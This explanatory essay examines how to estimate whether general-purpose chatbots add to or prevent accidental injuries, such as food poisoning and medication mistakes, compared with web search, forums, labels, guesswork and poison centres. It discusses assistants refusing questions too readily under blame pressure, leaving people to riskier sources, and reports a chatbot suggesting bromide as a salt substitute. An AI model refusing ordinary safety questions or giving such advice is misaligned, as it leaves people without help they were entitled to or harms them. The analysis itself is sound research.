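# Measuring how much chatbots add to accidental self-injury, compared with web search

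## What marginal harm means and how advice leads to injury

General-purpose chatbots ("assistants") such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about old food, cleaning products, household repairs and medicines, and some people hurt themselves after acting on the answer. Accidental self-injury is unintended physical harm to a person, or to someone in their care, from something the person did for another purpose, such as eating dinner or relieving a headache. Marginal harm is the number of such injuries with the assistant available, minus the number that would have happened if the same people had only their comparison source. The comparison source is whatever they would have used instead: a search engine, a forum, a product label, a poison line or nothing. Marginal harm is negative when the assistant prevents more injuries than it causes.

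The subtraction matters because most people who ask an assistant could have looked elsewhere. *Laypeople’s Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2024 survey of 281 Americans who used both chatbots and search engines for health questions. Of these, 62% went to a search engine first and 14% to a chatbot. Chatbot use has spread quickly since then, so those shares may have changed, but people probably still use both tools. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025) describes 27 people who thought aloud while looking things up. They moved between Google and ChatGPT according to how urgent or serious the matter was. Some of their questions were about ordinary hazards: whether a jellyfish sting needs a hospital, whether to take two antibiotics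 after skipping one, and whether all of a grandmother's medicines after eye surgery were safe.

### From a question to an injury

Suppose a roast turkey has sat on the table since lunch, and that evening someone wants to know whether it is still safe to eat. The person faces a hazard, asks about it, receives an answer, acts, and then gets food poisoning or stays well. An assistant can raise or lower the risk at each of these five steps.

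The hazard usually exists before anyone consults a chatbot, and many people know little about it. In *Comparisons of Cooking, Dietary, and Food Safety Characteristics*, a survey of second-year students at a university in Appalachia, only 30% of food-secure students and 35% of food-insecure students knew that leftover turkey can stay on the table for at most two hours. An assistant can also create the hazard by suggesting a risky act that the person would not otherwise have attempted (an induced act). A possible example, described in PBS News' *Using an AI chatbot for therapy or health advice* (2025), is a man who poisoned himself with bromide after ChatGPT suggested it as a replacement for salt.

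Next, the person decides whether to ask and how to word the question. A chat window makes it easy to ask about small things, so some people who would have sniffed the meat and eaten it will now check, which lowers their risk if the answer is good. Some people who would have thrown the turkey away will also ask, and asking can only raise their risk. The wording matters too, since someone who writes that the turkey smells fine may not think to mention that it sat out for six hours.

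At the third step, an answer can do harm by being wrong, or by leaving something out even though every sentence in it is true. It might give the correct temperature for reheating poultry but omit that reheating does not make poultry safe after an afternoon on the table. A chatbot can catch this by asking how long the food has been out, which an ordinary page of search results cannot do. Craig Smollin of the California Poison Control System, in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*, argues that assistants can explain what a substance is but cannot safely evaluate an exposure, because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. This is a strong argument for a poison line, whose staff can ask for all of those details, but a weaker one for a search engine, which does not collect them either. Smollin also warns that a conversation can begin with good advice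 and drift into unsafe advice as the user rephrases the question, so a safe first reply does not rule out harm from a later one.

Whether a person acts on an answer depends partly on how sure it makes them feel. Mendel's respondents reported fewer negative feelings after consulting chatbots than after consulting search engines. That is a small benefit if their turkey is safe to eat, but it could be false reassurance if it isn't. The survey did not test whether anyone behaved differently as a result. *The Rise of AI Search (2026)* argues that a single synthesised answer could speed up decisions and reduce scrutiny, with more overconfidence as one of the risks. Some of the people Wardle and colleagues observed were more cautious. They often skipped the AI-written summary above Google's search results and read the ordinary results instead. They also used ChatGPT while doubting its accuracy,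 so distrust does not guarantee that people ignore the advice. In an earlier survey that Wardle and colleagues cite, 31% of those who used ChatGPT for health information said they had changed medications because of it. That figure does not separate dangerous changes from sensible ones.

Most risky acts end without an injury. US poison centres handled nearly 2.1 million human exposures in 2024, and 83% of them were nontoxic or minimally toxic or had at most a minor effect, according to National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*. An unsafe act, meaning a step that experts judge likely enough to injure that people should avoid it, should therefore be distinguished from an injury. An assistant can also affect what happens after the act. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a woman who swallowed her husband's antidepressant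 by mistake and asked an AI platform what to do. It advised her to call Poison Control, and she was speaking to a specialist within minutes. A search engine might have led her to the same telephone number, in which case the referral, though good, made no difference compared with search.

An analyst can estimate the probability of injury by assigning a probability to each step and multiplying. Even without numbers, the chain shows that a bad answer leads to injury only if the person believes it, acts on it and is unlucky.

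### Accident, self-harm and misuse

Whether an injury counts as accidental depends on what the person intended. Someone who gets sick from eating old turkey only wanted dinner. Deliberate self-harm and misuse against others don't count, because the person intends to injure themselves or someone else.

Whether an answer is harmful depends on intent, because full and correct information protects a person trying to avoid an accident but helps a person planning an attack. Much of the thinking about marginal risk comes from work on attacks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of AI models with publicly downloadable weights as the extent to which they increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. In one of its examples, a language model can give accurate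 information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information is already on the internet. This reasoning only partly applies to accidents. The two-hour rule for turkey is on the internet too, but the marginal risk depends on whether the person using the chatbot would have found and read it before dinner.

Misrecorded intent can also distort the count of serious accidents. The National Capital Poison Center counted 77.8% of the 2024 exposures as unintentional and 17.7% as intentional. Major effects or death followed 0.3% of the unintentional exposures and 7.6% of the intentional ones. That is roughly 4,900 serious outcomes from accidents and 28,000 from intentional exposures. If record-keepers filed one in a hundred intentional exposures as accidents, and those cases were as severe as the rest, the count of serious accidents would rise by about 6%, which could easily be larger than any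 effect of assistants on accidents.

Classification errors of this kind are hard to rule out. The international classification of diseases sorts poisonings into unintentional, suicide, homicide and undetermined, according to *Poisoning deaths in China, 2006–2016*. *Autopsy rates and the misclassification of suicide and accident deaths* describes undetermined deaths as those in which it is impossible to know whether the person meant to die. Researchers must decide how to count these cases. In *Predicting and differentiating accidental and self-harm drug poisonings using health records data*, Simon, Wellman and colleagues (2026) grouped undetermined cases with accidents, but counted an event as self-harm if its records carried both kinds of code. They also note that the two kinds of poisoning affect overlapping populations, so excluding patients with a psychiatric history is not enough to separate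 them.

A recreational overdose is an accident under the definition above, because the person wanted intoxication and not injury, and health records often code it as one. But someone who knowingly takes a dangerous drug is quite different from someone with a question about turkey. An estimate that pools the two groups will mostly reflect drug overdoses, so it is better to report them separately.

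### Two outcomes, of which one stays unseen

Write Y₁ for what happens to the turkey's owner if she has the assistant, with 1 meaning that she falls ill and 0 that she does not, and Y₀ for what happens if she has only her comparison source. The effect of the assistant on her is Y₁ − Y₀. She lives through one of these evenings and not the other, so nobody ever observes the difference. Epidemiologists face the same problem with every drug and every pollutant. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, lays out the four kinds of person that result:

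| Type | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Doomed | injured | injured |
| Causal | injured | unhurt |
| Preventive | unhurt | injured |
| Immune | unhurt | unhurt |

Someone in a news story who fell ill after asking a chatbot may have been harmed by using it, or may have fallen ill even if they had used web search instead. People who avoided an injury because they used a chatbot rather than web search rarely make the news, because nothing happened to them.

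Researchers cannot measure the assistant's effect on an individual, so they estimate averages over groups, using a few standard quantities. The base rate is how often the injury happens, in a given population or per question, without any effect from the assistant. The risk difference is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it. The relative risk, or risk ratio, is the risk with the assistant divided by the risk without it. The numbers below are invented, and each row describes 100,000 people who ask about the hazard.

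| Question about | Injuries with comparison source only (base rate) | Injuries with assistant | Risk difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover food | 200 | 210 | +10 | 1.05 |
| Cleaning products | 4 | 8 | +4 | 2.0 |
| Missed medicine doses | 50 | 40 | −10 | 0.8 |

In this table, the 5% increase for leftover food hurts more people than the doubling for cleaning products, so the headline "Chatbots double injuries from cleaning products" would be true but misleading. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms for the same reason, and compares a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks with a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

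Across all three rows, 258 people were harmed after asking an assistant, and a perfect reporting system would record every case. Marginal harm is 258 minus the 254 expected with web search, or 4. For missed doses, the system would record 40 injuries linked to the assistant, even though the assistant had prevented 10 on balance.

An assistant's error rate also differs from its marginal harm. If the assistant misleads people on one in twenty questions about leftovers, but the web pages they would have read mislead them one time in ten, it may well reduce injuries. And if most of its errors lead people to throw away good food, those errors waste food but don't injure anyone. Quality scores for answers are an even less direct measure of injuries. In *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions*, Demirsoy and Dikici (2026) had experts rate answers about food poisoning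 on two standard scales, and note that neither scale verifies whether an answer is medically accurate.

A small risk difference can also hide large effects in both directions. The +10 for leftover food could mean that the assistant caused ten illnesses and prevented none, but it could equally mean that it caused 110 and prevented 100 in different people. In the second case, there is far more to gain from finding out which answers cause illness.

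The effect of an assistant is always relative to some alternative. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Likewise, using an assistant could be more dangerous than calling a poison line but safer than guessing. The effect can also differ between populations, so researchers need to specify which one they are studying. In Suzuki's hypothetical study, the exposure adds 9 percentage points to the risk in the whole population, but 5 points among the people who were actually exposed and 15 among those who were not. If the exposure were an assistant, its effect on current users would understate its effect on everyone else if they began using it.

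Poison centres recorded 609 exposures per 100,000 residents in 2024. To predict what follows from a question about medicine, however, an analyst needs the base rate among people who ask, who presumably have a reason to. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)* has modellers estimate the risk without AI from historical rates, case studies and expert judgement before estimating how much AI adds.

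### Who needs the figure

Developers have to decide whether an assistant should answer the turkey question, ask something back, add a warning or refuse. A person who is refused still has the turkey and is still hungry. Greenland argues more broadly that policy should rest on the effects of actions somebody can actually take, not on imagining that a bad outcome has gone away. Developers cannot simply choose to have no chatbot injuries, so when they consider a refusal, they should count the injuries that follow when the person relies on a search engine, a label or a guess instead.

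Developers' published principles allow for this comparison but do not make it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to minimise harm and to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe, and acknowledged that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train Claude. Its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, stresses the value of frank and substantive help, mentions supplementary guidelines on medical advice, and promises a discussion of how to weigh competing values when avoiding harm. In the turkey example, the weighing depends on whether the person would have found the two-hour rule anyway. If they would have, refusing has much the same effect as answering, but otherwise it could make someone ill.

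Blame can lead people to reject an AI system that would help. *When is using AI the rational choice (2025)* gives an invented medical example in which using an AI system raises the expected benefit from 0.18 to 0.40. The paper then subtracts a penalty for the blame that the person who chose the system would face whenever someone discovers that things would have gone better without it. This lowers the value of using the system to 0.15 for that person, who would then be wise to reject it even though it more than doubles the expected benefit to patients. A company that hears about every injury its assistant causes, but few of those it prevents, may have a similar reason to make the assistant refuse too often.

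Regulators have to choose which hazards deserve attention, so they need the absolute number of extra injuries, which is the risk difference multiplied by the number of people who ask. They also need to know whether anyone has measured the baseline. When Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of the misuse of open models, they judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. A judge must decide about one injured person. A relative risk can inform that decision, but it cannot show whether the claimant was "doomed" or "causal" in Suzuki's sense.

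For poison centres, the relevant comparison is often with a call to their own staff. In UVA Blue Ridge Poison Center's *The Claudius Project & AI* (2026), Dr Christopher Holstege advises people to call the centre and not to rely on the internet or AI. If assistants replace such calls, they could add to injuries even if they give better answers than a search engine. If they mostly prompt calls that nobody would otherwise have made, as may have happened with the woman in New Jersey, assistants could reduce injuries. To find out which is happening, a centre has to ask callers what prompted them to call and find some way to count the people who never called.

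## Choosing what the chatbot is compared with

The base rate for leftover food in the earlier table, 200 illnesses per 100,000 people, was an average. Without the assistant, some of those people would have searched the web, some would have asked a forum or read the packaging, and the rest would have smelled the meat and decided for themselves. The next table separates these groups. The numbers are again invented, and for simplicity the risk with the assistant is the same in every group.

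| Without the assistant, they would have | Share of people | Illnesses per 100,000 with that source only | Illnesses per 100,000 with the assistant | Marginal harm per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| searched the web | 60% | 170 | 210 | +40 |
| asked a forum | 10% | 240 | 210 | −30 |
| read the label | 10% | 150 | 210 | +60 |
| guessed | 20% | 295 | 210 | −85 |
| Everyone | 100% | 200 | 210 | +10 |

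The assistant leads to 40 more illnesses than web search would and 85 fewer than guesswork would. Each figure is correct for the people who would otherwise have used that source, so the overall figure depends on the size of each group. If 40% would have searched and 40% would have guessed, marginal harm would be −15 instead of +10, even though nobody's answers had changed. An estimate therefore needs evidence on how many people would use each source and how safe it is for them.

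### Web search, before and after AI summaries

A search engine shows several pages at once, usually with their publishers visible, so a careful reader can choose a food-safety agency over a recipe blog. But the reader still has to work out which page applies to a turkey that has been out since lunch.

In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) asked 5,000 US adults to judge written medical cases before and after searching the internet. Searching made their diagnoses slightly more accurate but made no difference to triage, which means deciding how urgently a case needs care. Triage matters more after most accidents, since a person who has swallowed the wrong tablet already knows what happened and needs to know whether to go to hospital. On this evidence, search neither helps nor hurts that decision much. However, the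 participants judged written cases rather than their own emergencies, and the study did not test whether search stops people from doing something dangerous.

What people get from a search also depends on how far down the page they read. For *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, Birkun and Gautam (2023) typed ten queries into Google in December 2022 and January 2023 about bleeding, chest pain, choking, seizures and people who were not breathing. They scored the short answers displayed above the ordinary results against Red Cross guidelines. They excluded two-thirds of the 98 answers, mostly for not addressing the question. Of the 27 different answers that remained, only three included advice to call an ambulance. Eighteen included advice that contradicted the guidelines, such as baking soda for chest pain, or was unsuitable for an untrained person, such as applying a tourniquet.

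The web pages Google had taken these answers from were considerably better. Twenty-two of the 27 gave an emergency number, though most of the numbers were American and the researchers had set their location to the United Kingdom. The pages covered more of the recommended steps than the answers did, but many still left out important ones. Birkun and Gautam suggest that Google's software copied the passage that most resembled the query, and so missed essential instructions elsewhere on the page.

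A chatbot can be compared with at least two parts of web search: the answer at the top of the results and the linked pages below it. Birkun and Gautam expect people in an emergency to follow the top answer, which is plausible, but they did not observe anyone doing so. A researcher who credits search with everything on the linked pages will make search look safer than it is for people in a hurry.

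Google has since added AI Overviews, which are search summaries written by a language model. The 2023 results do not apply to them. A model that writes a summary from whole pages could include the advice to call an ambulance that the copied passage lacked, but it could also introduce mistakes that were in none of the pages. Directly comparing answers from search and chat can settle which happens more often. Wardle and colleagues observed that some people skip the summary, so its effect on safety also depends on how many people read it.

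AI summaries create a deeper problem for the estimate, because web search now contains the technology under study. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper on how developers report risk, describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline assumes a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the AI models already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

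In the leftover-food example, suppose there are 170 illnesses when search results have no AI summary and 200 when they do. The assistant's marginal harm then drops from +40 to +10 among people who would have searched, and from +10 to −8 across all users. The assistant now appears to prevent illness, but only because another AI product has made the alternative worse.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer considering whether to have its chatbot refuse questions about leftovers should use search as it is today, including AI summaries, because many of the users it turns away will search instead. A health agency that wants to know how AI has affected food poisoning should use search without AI. This second comparison is becoming harder to make, because researchers have to remove the summaries themselves, find people who never see them, or use differences in when they were introduced,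 such as the French rollout.

### Forums, labels and guesswork

On a forum, people who reply can ask how long the turkey was out, and anyone who spots a dangerous reply can object to it. However, the person who posted the question may know nothing about those who answer, and may have to wait for them. A correction only protects someone who reads it before acting, so a researcher judging how well a forum corrects bad advice should record how long the first dangerous reply went unchallenged and whether the person who asked came back to read the challenge. Someone who finds the thread through a search engine a year later can see both the reply and the objection, so the thread might be fairly safe for that reader even if it was dangerous for the person who started it.

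People use forums for health questions and appear to take the advice. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 adults from several countries in May 2024. In the previous year, 28% had used a health forum, 40% social media and 21% a chatbot. Respondents rated all these sources about the same for quality and trustworthiness. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 48% said they had followed the advice and 19% said they had checked it elsewhere. Both figures were higher for forums, social media, health websites and search engines.

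If people are more likely to follow advice from a forum than from a chatbot, an equally bad answer will hurt more people on the forum. An audit that compares only the text of the answers will miss this. But the survey is weak evidence for such a difference, because it has few chatbot users and people asked the sources different questions. About half of search-engine users had looked up medication, compared with 27% of chatbot users, who asked relatively often about diet and fitness. People may be more or less willing to follow advice about stretching than advice about tablets. The figures are also two and a half years old, and chatbots have improved a great deal since then.

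A product label has the advantage of describing the exact product in the person's hand, because its author knows what is in the bottle. An assistant may have to infer this from a brand name. But the label stays the same whatever the circumstances. For example, the use-by date on a turkey is reliable only if the turkey has been kept in the fridge.

Labels also fail when people see them and carry on regardless. Noticing, understanding and remembering a warning are all easier to measure than obeying it, but they prevent injuries only if behaviour also changes. *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?*, a meta-analysis by Cox, Wogalter and colleagues (1997), addresses whether it does. Researchers have disagreed about how often warnings change behaviour, and some have found no measurable effect from on-product warnings.

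People are much more likely to obey a warning when obeying is easy. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017) describes an experiment in which a sign warned people that a door was broken and could injure them. The sign had almost no effect unless another door was only several feet away. Signs about eye injuries in racquetball led more players to wear goggles only when the goggles were right beside the court. The turkey's owner would lose dinner by obeying the label, so an assistant that suggests something else to cook may achieve more than a correct label. An analyst who assumes that everyone obeys the label will overstate the assistant's marginal harm.

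Some people would have asked nobody, and their risk depends on what they already know and how cautious they are. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* provides some evidence on how laypeople judge medical urgency. Given cases designed to represent those people really encounter, they recognised 79% of emergencies but only 35% of the problems they could have treated at home. They mostly erred towards seeking care. With the cases researchers traditionally use, they recognised 68% of emergencies and 47% of home-treatable problems. The choice of test cases alone can therefore move the "no advice" baseline by about ten percentage points.

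This doesn't show that guessing is safe, because participants in such a study know that they are looking at a medical problem. Someone who has never heard of the two-hour rule has no reason to be cautious about food that has been left out. Guessing is probably safest when a hazard looks alarming, and an assistant can help most when the hazard looks ordinary, provided that the person thinks to ask.

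### The poison line

For poisonings, the most demanding comparison is with a call to a poison centre. The staff who answer include nurses and pharmacists trained in toxicology. They ask for the details that determine the risk and can call back to check on the patient. At seven US centres, the first call about an exposure averaged 10.8 minutes, and cases averaged 1.6 follow-ups.

These figures come from *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments* (Metz, Marsolais and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND. Metz and colleagues estimate that the centres return $16.77 in benefits for every dollar spent, or between about $13 and $29 under other assumptions. America's Poison Centers, the centres' national association, paid for the study. The study's advisory group included Christopher Holstege, the director who advises people to call his centre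 rather than rely on AI.

The return is large, but most of it is saved money and time. Of roughly $3.1 billion in annual benefits, about $2.5 billion comes from avoided medical care, shorter hospital stays and the working hours that these save. In a typical case, a parent calls about a child who has licked something harmless, is reassured, and stays at home instead of going to the emergency department. The remaining $574 million is the value of lives saved by doctors who trained at poison centres and later treated patients in hospital. Metz and colleagues assigned no value to deaths prevented by the calls themselves, because they found only one study on this. That study covered a single state and found no statistically significant effect on deaths, but its estimate was imprecise and mortality was not its main subject.

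A poison line probably gives safer advice than a search engine, and RAND's interviews with doctors support this. But the study does not estimate how many injuries each call prevents, and that number is needed to estimate marginal harm. An analyst using the poison line as a baseline would need to get it another way, for example by having toxicologists judge how callers' cases would have gone without the advice.

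The RAND figures also show unnecessary hospital visits, which a count of injuries leaves out. An assistant that sent every worried parent to hospital might cause no more injuries than a poison line, but it would waste a great deal of time and money. Unnecessary visits are therefore worth reporting beside marginal harm, so that an assistant does not score well simply by sending people to hospital too readily.

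How often the poison line is the right comparison depends on whether people ask before or after an exposure. Between 2011 and 2023, US poison centres received far fewer requests for information but only slightly fewer calls about actual exposures. Metz and colleagues think that online sources probably replaced many of these requests. If so, someone who wonders whether two medicines are safe together would now usually search the web, but someone who has already taken them by mistake may still telephone. The two questions therefore need different baselines. The poison line is also changing. Seven of the 46 centres that answered RAND's survey offered text messages or live online chat with trained staff, and 35 more planned to add online chat within five years.

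### Finding out where people would have gone

Surveys of which sources people use are a poor guide to what they would have used instead of a chatbot. In Yun and Bickmore's sample, 98% had used a search engine for health information in the previous year, but the average person had used 2.8 kinds of source. Someone who generally uses Google might not have used it for a particular question.

Poison-centre researchers have long asked the better question, which is what callers would have done without the centre. Metz and colleagues collected nine studies that asked it. On average, 45% of callers would have gone to an emergency department or called an ambulance, and 28% would have telephoned another health care provider. The results varied widely. The emergency-department share was 70% in an Arizona study from 2008 and 37% in one from 2024, and in Iowa it fell from 68% to 41% between 2004 and 2013.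 Differences in wording or in the choice of callers probably account for much of the spread, since two Californian studies only three years apart, in 1995 and 1998, found 25% and 58%. Callers may also have become less inclined to go to hospital. RAND's summary has no category for searching the web or asking a chatbot.

Researchers can get better answers by asking people soon after the conversation what they would have used instead of the chatbot for that particular question, and by including "nothing", "a different chatbot" and "a friend or relative" among the options. People may still misjudge themselves, and few like to admit that they would have acted without checking.

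Usage logs provide a check on these answers. With permission, a researcher can look at how the same people handled similar questions before they had the assistant, or where they went when it was unavailable or refused to answer. Refusals are especially informative for developers because they show what people do without the assistant's answer, which is what the comparison is meant to describe. Logs also show whether someone searched the web first. If they turned to the assistant because the search results were confusing, the alternative to the assistant was to act while still confused.

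One company's log will not record a telephone call, a glance at a label or a question to someone in the next room. It also has no record of people who would have done nothing, so surveys have to identify them. Where logs and surveys both fall short, analysts usually rely on experts, and need to check that the experts are paying attention. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a simple test in which the modellers falsified three of twelve probability estimates, along with the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review.

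The shares need to be fairly precise. In the first table, moving eight percentage points of users from "searched the web" to "guessed" would reduce marginal harm from +10 to zero. A random survey of about 300 people measures a share of 20% to within four or five points. Even if everyone answered accurately, that would barely be enough to tell whether the assistant did harm. The shares will also differ between hazards. The people Wardle and colleagues observed chose between Google and ChatGPT partly by how urgent the matter was, so a survey about leftovers cannot be used for electrical repairs.

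The groups may also differ in more than where they look. People who would have guessed may be younger, more confident or hungrier than those who would have searched, and may read the assistant's answers less carefully. The table's risk of 210 for everyone is an assumption. Researchers should estimate the risk with the assistant separately for each group, and should not apply the danger of guessing in one population to another.

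### Where the marginal approach came from

The idea of judging AI by the risk it adds entered the policy debate through arguments about open models, whose weights anybody can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, credits an early policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others with urging people to think this way. Kapoor and colleagues then turned the advice into a six-step procedure for misuse, which an analyst can adapt to accidents:

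1. Identify the threat. For accidents, this means saying who does what, and how it injures them.
2. Establish the existing risk, which here is the base rate with comparison sources only.
3. List the existing defences, such as child-resistant caps, smoke alarms and poison lines.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds risk beyond the first three steps.
5. Ask how easily new defences could reduce the added risk. A developer might, for instance, train the assistant to ask how long food has been out.
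6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, including the shares of people who would have used each source.

The third step is easy to neglect. Poisoning deaths among US children under five fell from more than 200 in 1972 to fewer than 50 a year between 1994 and 2020, a period in which child-resistant containers and other safeguards improved. A cap that a toddler cannot open protects the child whether the parent consulted a chatbot, a forum or nobody. Effective safeguards like this make all the sources safer and so tend to shrink the difference between them.

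The procedure can find that a new technology adds a little risk or a lot. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but considerable risk when used to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open models made them much easier for non-experts to produce. The judgement about software flaws applied to the models of that time, and anyone relying on it now would have to redo the assessment. Assessments of accidental injury would also need regular updates, because chatbots and the tools they are compared with change every few months.

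Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged two limits of their procedure: it does not weigh added risks against added benefits, and it covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. For accidents, the second limit matters most with induced acts. Nobody listing kitchen hazards would have included replacing table salt with bromide. Because the base rate of such an act is close to zero, almost all the resulting injuries count as marginal harm, and an analyst who studies only familiar hazards will miss them.

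The approach is now recommended more often than it is used. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and other models.

### Can a baseline excuse harm?

The freedom to choose a baseline is also the main weakness of the approach. A company that wants a reassuring result can compare its assistant with guesswork or with the least reliable forum it can find. Even an honest comparison can make harmful errors look acceptable. An assistant that misleads people half as often as web pages do is an improvement, but its errors still make people ill, and its developer may be able to correct them.

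David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, rejects the marginal approach on these grounds. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering a second, equally careless laboratory would obviously not make the first one's conduct acceptable. Krueger is concerned with catastrophes, and the analogy is weaker for an assistant, because the careless laboratory offers the public nothing in return and closing it would not send anyone to the second, whereas a person whose assistant refuses to answer will often go elsewhere. Still, he is right that "they would have been hurt anyway" is a poor defence for a mistake that was easy to fix.

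Small increases can also add up. Suppose a developer compares each new version of its assistant with the previous one and accepts a rise in injuries of up to 3%. If every version adds 2%, each one passes, but after twelve versions injuries have risen by 27%. Krueger makes a similar point about several companies acting at once, since ten developers who each add 1% together add about 10%. He also notes that a company can bring any increase under a limit by dividing it into smaller steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected, and that companies have no common baseline.

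The most worrying baseline is a competitor's product. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks that AI companies had published by October 2025 in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At least six of thirteen organisations referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to relax safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

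These frameworks deal with severe risks such as biological weapons, where the reasoning has some force. A determined attacker can look for the least protected model, so extra protection on other models may achieve little. Williams and colleagues doubt even this, since attackers may not know which model is weakest or may find it hard to switch. For accidents, the argument fails almost completely, because people aren't looking for the least protected model. Someone unsure whether a turkey is safe to eat asks whichever assistant is on their phone. If its developer lowers its standards to match a rival's, its users get worse answers and the rival's users are no better off. Williams and colleagues make the same point about bad health advice, arguing that the total harm grows with the number of people exposed to it.

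Comparing rival chatbots only with each other can also miss harm that they all cause. For example, two popular assistants might both wrongly say that reheating will make unsafe turkey safe to eat. If either were unavailable, its users would ask the other and still get sick. Each company could then truthfully report zero marginal harm relative to its competitor, even though people are getting sick who would have been fine using web search. Williams and colleagues offer a legal parallel in which a worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

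*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but calls basing release decisions on that comparison a "slippery slope". The problem is especially serious for open models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Even so, the subtraction is worth using. Williams and colleagues themselves consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and note that other industries use it. A principle in European transport regulation, for instance, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, add a practical argument for comparison. Organisations often cannot establish how often either a new AI system or the process it replaces is right, they say, because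 outcomes arrive late, cost too much to check or never become known. They propose comparing the two systems directly instead.

Most of the objections concern baselines that move and totals that nobody reports. Researchers can address both by keeping one baseline fixed at a stated date and publishing the absolute figure, which counts all injuries among people who asked the assistant, including those that would have happened anyway. Absolute risk is very hard to estimate for catastrophes because they are rare and have few precedents, but food poisoning and medication mistakes are common enough that researchers can at least attempt it. The absolute figure also shows how much room for improvement remains. If an assistant has no marginal harm but its users have 210 illnesses per 100,000, it may still be able to help prevent those illnesses.

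For leftover food, the developer in the invented example should publish three numbers per 100,000 users: 210 illnesses in total, 8 fewer than with today's alternatives, and 10 more than with the alternatives that existed before AI search summaries.

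## Comparing the answers that chatbots and search engines give

The risks in the tables so far were invented. An answer audit is a natural first step towards replacing them with real ones. The auditor puts the same questions to a chatbot and a search engine, and experts judge what could happen to someone who followed each answer. An audit is fairly cheap, puts nobody in danger, and is easy to repeat when a new model comes out. But it covers only one step between a question and an injury. People do not always get good advice from a model that can give it, or follow the advice they get.

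### Running an audit

The result depends heavily on where the questions come from. Search queries and chat logs show what people really ask, but most of those questions could never lead to an injury, so an auditor who draws 200 at random may find only a few that could. Injury records contain only cases that ended in injury, but they rarely show what the person asked beforehand, or whether they asked anything.

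Google DeepMind's ASIMOV, a set of safety tests for robots, shows one way to turn injury records into questions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the original version, which used a surveillance system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from roughly 100 US hospitals. For the second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite such reports as short scenarios, each with a possible action. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the action is to tell her immediately. Five people judged which injury was most likely, how severe it would be, and whether the action would help. The finished set has 319 scenarios.

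Three leading models of the time identified the likely injury in 92% of cases on average, but top models scored only 74% on judging the effect of an action. Judging actions is closer to what an assistant does when someone asks for advice, so the 74% score is more relevant here.

An auditor would need to adapt this method for chatbots. Someone about to have an accident does not describe the scene as a hospital report does, so the auditor should write what that person might have typed beforehand, without hinting at the danger. Jindal and colleagues made rare types of injury more frequent than they are in the hospital data. This helps to find errors, but the auditor would have to reweight the questions by how often people ask them to estimate the overall error rate for a real population. The researchers also discarded scenarios on which their raters disagreed, which makes scoring easier but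 may exclude the ambiguous hazards on which people most need advice.

The original ASIMOV work also used a model to add a detail that reverses the correct answer to a scenario. For example, turkey is safe to eat after one hour on the table but not after six. Asking a source both versions shows whether its answer depends on the danger or whether it always says to throw the food away.

The auditor should then ask each question as an ordinary person would. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) entered 222 medical questions into the public websites of four chatbots, with no additional instructions. The auditor should also enter the same words into the search engine on the same day, and record the location, the exact model and whether the chatbot could search the web.

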